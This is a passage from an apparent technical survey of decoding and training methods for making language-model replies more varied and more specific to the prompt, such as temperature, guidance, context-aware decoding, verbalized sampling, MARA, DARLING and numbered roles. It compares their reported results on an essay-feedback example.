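An assistant that keeps praising the student's essay could improve by varying its replies more or by making each reply depend more on what she wrote. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. The formula for mutual information implies that making replies to one essay more varied also makes them less informative about that essay, unless the variety of replies across all essays grows by at least as much.

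### Temperature and truncation

The simplest way to vary a model's output is to raise its temperature, t. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even.

Suppose a model writing a story about a doctor has just produced "Dr." For the next token, it gives Amelia a probability of 85%, Emma 14% and Ruth 0.95%, and spreads the last 0.05% evenly over 50,000 fragments that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.4, Amelia falls only to 70%, while the fragments rise to about 8% in total. Each fragment is still very unlikely, but the higher temperature makes every one of them more likely, and the increases add up. If every step were like this one, a story of 60 tokens would contain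 four or five fragments on average.

Slocum and colleagues print two stories that their preference-tuned model wrote at a temperature of 1.4. One has a new doctor, Amari, and a sister instead of the usual father. The other starts with Dr. Amelia again, then breaks down into fragments of computer code.

Developers limit this damage by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. If that fraction is a tenth, the cut-off in the example is 8.5%, which keeps Amelia and Emma and removes the fragments, but also removes Ruth.

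None of these methods can supply content that has almost no probability under the model. In the earlier calculation, the critical reply to the student had a probability of about one in a million after preference tuning. If its opening words were that rare, truncation would remove them, and a temperature high enough to produce them would also produce a lot of nonsense.

Higher temperatures also damage reasoning. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give the example of a model adding up what a girl spent on soccer gear. When it reaches the price of the cleats, its most probable next number is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. If it samples 30 instead, it gets 105. The researchers define the risk at such a point as the accuracy lost when the model samples the next token and then chooses the most probable token at every later step.

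Researchers trained a small classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, the points where random sampling is risky. The model then takes its most probable token at those points and samples freely elsewhere. On three sets of mathematics problems, this gave a better balance of accuracy and varied wording than min-p alone, mainly at higher temperatures. But to label the risky points, they needed problems with known answers, and feedback on an essay has no known answer.

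Raising the temperature makes replies more varied but not more specific to the prompt. At an extremely high temperature, every token is about equally likely whatever the prompt is, so the replies vary as much as possible and contain almost no information about the prompt.

### Subtracting what the model would have written anyway

Other methods change which words the model favours. The model predicts the next word twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software amplifies the difference. Image generators used this technique, called classifier-free guidance, before Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to ordinary language models. Before rescaling, the new log-probability of a word w after a prompt c is

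log p(w) + ω · (log p(w|c) − log p(w))

Both predictions also take account of the words already written. The strength of the guidance is ω, and a value of 1 gives ordinary sampling. The formula is closely related to the maximum mutual information (MMI) score of 2015, because it can be rearranged as

ω · [log p(w|c) − (1 − 1/ω) · log p(w)]

The part in square brackets is the MMI score with λ = 1 − 1/ω. A strength of 2 therefore sets λ to 0.5 and doubles the whole score, which has the same effect in sampling as halving the temperature.

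In the earlier MMI example, "I don't know" is 4 times as likely as a specific reply under ordinary sampling. If we treat each reply as a single unit, guidance with a strength of 2 makes the specific reply 12.5 times as likely as "I don't know".

Sanchez and colleagues found that after the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance made words connected with dragons and Paris more likely and unrelated words such as "Queensland" and "1913" less likely. Guidance also reduced variety, as the halved temperature would suggest. The average entropy of a Falcon model's next-word predictions dropped from 5.4 to 4.7. On a programming test, a guidance strength of 1.25 slightly raised the share of problems that a small model solved on one try, from 11.0% to 11.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 100 tries from 22.0% to 18.9%.

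The researchers also asked people to compare a chatbot's replies with and without guidance. The instructions concerned manner, such as answering sadly or enthusiastically, and the software subtracted the chatbot's prediction under its default instructions. At a guidance strength of 3, people thought the guided reply followed the instructions better 75% of the time. This was the best result among several strengths, and the study collected only 611 votes in all. The guidance did not apply to the user's own message, and the guided replies were no more relevant to it (52%). The result therefore shows that guidance can make a model follow a neglected instruction, but not that it makes a model use the material a person provides.

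A request for feedback contains both an instruction to comment and an essay to comment on. Subtracting the prediction without either would be a poor comparison, because a model with no instruction wouldn't be writing feedback. Context-aware decoding removes only the document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, choose each word y with a probability proportional to

p(y|c,x) · [p(y|c,x) / p(y|x)]^α

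where x is the request and c is the document. This is guidance with a strength of 1 + α. The ratio in brackets measures how much the document raises the probability of the word, and its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. Shi and colleagues say that they share the intuition behind the MMI objective.

One test of context-aware decoding gives a model a question and a document containing the answer, but with that answer replaced by a random name. A model that relies on the document should give the new name. LLaMA-30B, a base model, did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with context-aware decoding. In another test, models had to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's success rate from 25.8% to 50.6%.

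These gains in dependence on the prompt are large, but models that already follow instructions have less room to improve. The larger of two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on the altered documents but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones, which had been part of its training.

In the essay example, context-aware decoding would not boost "This is a thoughtful, well-argued essay", which is about as likely with the student's text as without it. It would boost "class sizes", but it would equally boost the student's claim that the grades prove her point, because her essay makes those words more likely too. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises the method for treating the document as trustworthy.

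 It adds that too much contrast disrupts the text when the document and the model's own expectations already agree.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a safeguard that measures how much the document changes the model's next-word prediction. Where the change is small and the model is confident, the safeguard uses the prediction made without the document. This makes sense for factual questions, where a document that changes nothing can be ignored. In feedback on an essay, it could bring back the stock phrases, because those come from confident predictions that the essay hardly affects.

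### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling alongside their account of typicality bias. With this method, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The user can then take all five, pick one at random, or pick one according to the probabilities the model stated, and can repeat the request to get more. Verbalized sampling doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so anyone can use it.

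The researchers argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets one particular joke, while a request for jokes with probabilities gets a range of jokes, which may resemble the spread the model learned from its original training text. As evidence, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. When asked for one state at a time, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

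For creative writing, the researchers collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from a range of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the mean embedding distance as a percentage. The numbers in brackets are human ratings of variety from a separate, smaller test, in which people rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
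|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of responses with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of direct prompting, but much of the gain came from asking for a list. Measured by embedding distance, a plain list achieved 89% of the improvement for jokes and about 60% to 65% for stories and poems. Human raters also found that a plain list gave most of the improvement for jokes, but they saw little benefit from it for stories and poems. The request for probabilities may therefore matter more for stories and poems than the embedding distances suggest.

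The stories differ in substance. When a model was prompted directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", it kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song. Users can get more variety by asking only for responses below a stated probability. According to an AI judge, asking for lists, with or without probabilities, somewhat lowered the quality of smaller models' writing and had less effect on larger models.

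### Can prompting recover what training removed?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 70B at successive stages of training, using poems. With direct prompting, the variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, while direct prompting retained less than a quarter.

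Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude from the Olmo 3 models that changes at generation time alone cannot restore the lost variety. Their evidence includes the test described earlier, in which making the Think models skip their reasoning barely changed how varied their answers were.

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A model that skips its reasoning is still being asked for one answer, while verbalized sampling changes the kind of response requested. The poems show that the variety missing from a model's default answers may still be available on request, which rules out the strongest reading of Karouzos and colleagues' claim, at least for that model and task. But a third of the base model's variety was still missing, so the poems don't show that prompting can fully restore it.

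The models also differ in size by a factor of ten. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from verbalized sampling, so it might recover much less variety from a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. Running the method on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would settle much of the disagreement. However, equal variety scores would not prove that a model had recovered the same ideas, because embedding distance measures how far apart responses are, not what they contain.

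If an assistant writes five comments on the essay, the one about class sizes has more chances to appear, though all five could still be platitudes. The researchers did not test whether their method made responses more specific, but it could help indirectly by giving MMI reranking more varied candidates to choose from. In 2015, MMI reranking worked poorly when every candidate was dull. Software could ask for several comments and keep the one that best predicts which essay it was written for.

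### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Prompting works around the effects of training, while several groups have changed the training itself. Slocum and colleagues start from the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the assistant's responses, so subtracting the penalty rewards variety. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the assistant writes text that the reference model finds improbable, so the penalty also discourages odd text. In ordinary preference tuning, β controls both. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, written here as κ, and train the assistant to maximise

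E[r(x,y)] + κ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

If κ equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Otherwise the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/κ) · exp(r(x,y)/κ)

In the earlier case where four in five labelers prefer the praise-and-advice reply to the critical one, the assistant still gives the praise-and-advice reply 99.9999% of the time with κ at 0.1. That share falls to 99.9% with κ at 0.2, 94% at 0.5, and 80% at 1, where it matches the share of labelers who prefer that reply.

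The student's chance of getting the critical reply would rise from one in a million to one in five. But the method brings back minority responses whether or not they are specific, so if four in five labelers had preferred the criticism, it would have brought the empty praise back to one reply in five.

The new optimum is the ordinary optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/κ. This works like a temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, so the responses stay in the same order of likelihood. A response full of code fragments remains less likely than a coherent one, whereas raising the ordinary per-token temperature can reverse that order.

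Slocum and colleagues compared their method with DPO on a Mistral model, using nine combinations of a variety measure and a quality measure. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and it beat every truncation method they tried on six. Quality still declined as κ rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense.

Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the more varied model needed 84 attempts to match the DPO model's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best because the most likely answer to those is usually right.

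### Raising the reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues even out the odds between equally good answers, which ordinary tuning preserves, by paying more for those that the reference model seldom gives. They choose one good answer z as an anchor, normally the most common, and give every answer above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers become equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues call this mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA).

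In the earlier mathematics example, the two correct solutions start with probabilities of 30% and 2%. With β at 0.1, MARA raises the reward for the rarer one from 1 to 1 + 0.1 · log 15, or about 1.27. The optimal policy then produces each solution about half the time, compared with 94% and 6% under the ordinary reward.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward by the current probability of the outcome. At the start of training, the common solution would earn 1/0.30, or about 3.3, each time it appeared, and the rare one would earn 1/0.02, or 50. The larger reward offsets the rare solution being sampled less often. Without a KL penalty, the final probabilities are proportional to the original rewards, so an answer with half the reward of another would appear half as often. MARA with a small β would nearly eliminate that answer if it fell below the threshold.

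MARA could in principle also make answers less generic. In the earlier "What are you doing?" example, sharpening raised "I don't know" from 2% of the output to about 25%. If all 197 possible replies passed the threshold, MARA would lower that share to about 0.5%. Real comments are harder to count, though, because MARA treats every wording as a separate answer and an assistant can word a platitude in thousands of ways.

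The results on creative requests are mixed. The small chat model described earlier gave about four meaningfully different answers both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. With MARA it averaged 4.14, or 4.62 with a different form of the KL penalty, and only the second figure is clearly higher than the ordinary results. MARA's answers were no more varied in embedding distance than those from ordinary training, and less varied than the original model's.

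### Multiplying variety by quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward variety directly. Their method, DARLING, has the model write several responses to a prompt. A classifier then decides which of them are equivalent, and each response earns

quality score × share of the other responses that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, all with a quality score of 6, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each joke's reward is its quality score multiplied by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. The two jokes that share a pun each differ from two of the other three, so their reward is 6 × 2/3, or 4. The other two get the full 6. The average is 5, so training makes the repeated pun less likely and the other jokes more likely. With a reward for quality alone, all four would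 get the same score. Because the reward is a product, an unusual but bad joke still gets a low one.

The table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of figures shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The second shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares each version's answers with another model's.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate |
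|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Diverse preference optimization | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers. DARLING, which also rewards variety, preserved them and had the best win rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues think rewarding variety led the model to explore more during training and so find better responses.

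Diverse preference optimization, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes only how training pairs for DPO are chosen. It uses the most unusual good response as the preferred one and a common response as the rejected one. In one comparison, it kept most of the variety but improved quality less than training on quality alone did.

DARLING's count of distinct answers may be somewhat inflated. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the NoveltyBench classifier that later counted the answers, so the model could have learned to exploit errors that both classifiers make.

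One of their examples also shows that answers can become more varied but follow the prompt less closely. A user shopping for a leather wallet asks for one store to check first and says they don't need to hear the whole thought process. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times out of four. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, which are better suited to leather wallets, but it justified each choice in detail even though the user had said they didn't need that.

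*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty word by word. A small network predicts the model's internal state after each word, and its error becomes a bonus whenever the model doesn't choose its most probable word. The network gradually learns to predict familiar choices, so they stop earning the bonus.

In summaries by Gemma-2B, the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.404 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.213 after ordinary RLHF. The curiosity bonus raised it to 0.284, recovering 37% of the loss without lowering reward. The recovery was only about 18% when measured by embedding similarity, so the method restored more variety in wording than in meaning, and variety in wording has limited value in a summary.

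### Training numbered roles

Most of these methods make a model more varied whether or not the user wants variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lets the user choose by training one model to answer as six numbered roles, using instructions as bare as "You are role 3." A user can ask all six roles for several ideas, or leave the roles out when asking for something like the capital of Australia.

During training, each role answers the same prompt. Leaving aside penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting, a response earns

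λ_q · quality + λ_d · gate · distance to the nearest other response

The weights λ_q and λ_d set the balance between quality and variety. The gate is 1 if the response reaches a quality threshold based on five responses by the original model to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise, so a strange response below the threshold gets no reward for being different. Difference is measured from the nearest response rather than as an average, so that five similar answers aren't rewarded because one outlier is far from them.

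For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, mean embedding distance on open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* dataset rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Diverse preference optimization reached 0.274, and the better of two DARLING versions reached 0.203. Without the roles, average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The roles added little when the model had to propose a new scientific paper based on earlier ones (0.155 to 0.176).

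The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. Giving the original model role numbers without training added much less variety. Training for variety without the quality reward produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles.

When the model could reason before answering, embedding distance on the open-ended requests reached 0.909, which is a similarity of about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.11 between answers to entirely different requests, so some of the model's answers may have had little to do with the question. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and may have used different embedding models. But quality scores on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 when reasoning was on, which is consistent with this possibility.

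In one example with reasoning switched off, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* but also *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The list is more varied, but *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly thriller, is a weaker answer than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

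### Which remedies researchers have tested for specificity

Most of the evidence concerns variety rather than specificity. General quality scores partly indicate whether an answer fits its prompt, but a comment such as "well-argued" can score well and still apply to any essay.

| Remedy | Effect on variety | Test of dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, with or without truncation | Increases it, mostly in wording | None |
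| Classifier-free guidance | Reduces it | Following instructions about manner |
| Context-aware decoding | Not measured | Altered documents |
| Verbalized sampling | Increases it | None |
| Separate weight for entropy | Increases it | None |
| MARA | Mixed results | None |
| DARLING and diverse preference optimization | Preserve it better than training on quality alone | None |
| Curiosity bonus | Increases it, mostly in wording | None |
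| Numbered roles | Increases it on most tasks | None |

Of these methods, only context-aware decoding has passed a test in which the answer had to change with the user's material, and that test used short factual answers. Remedies aimed at the reward model, such as the altered training pairs that made it favor vague answers less, have not yet been shown to affect an assistant's own replies.

*GOODPOINT* made comments on papers more specific with training that included pairs ranking a good comment above a generic rewrite. The diversity objectives don't include that comparison, so they don't directly train an assistant to prefer the remark about class sizes to a new way of saying "well-argued".
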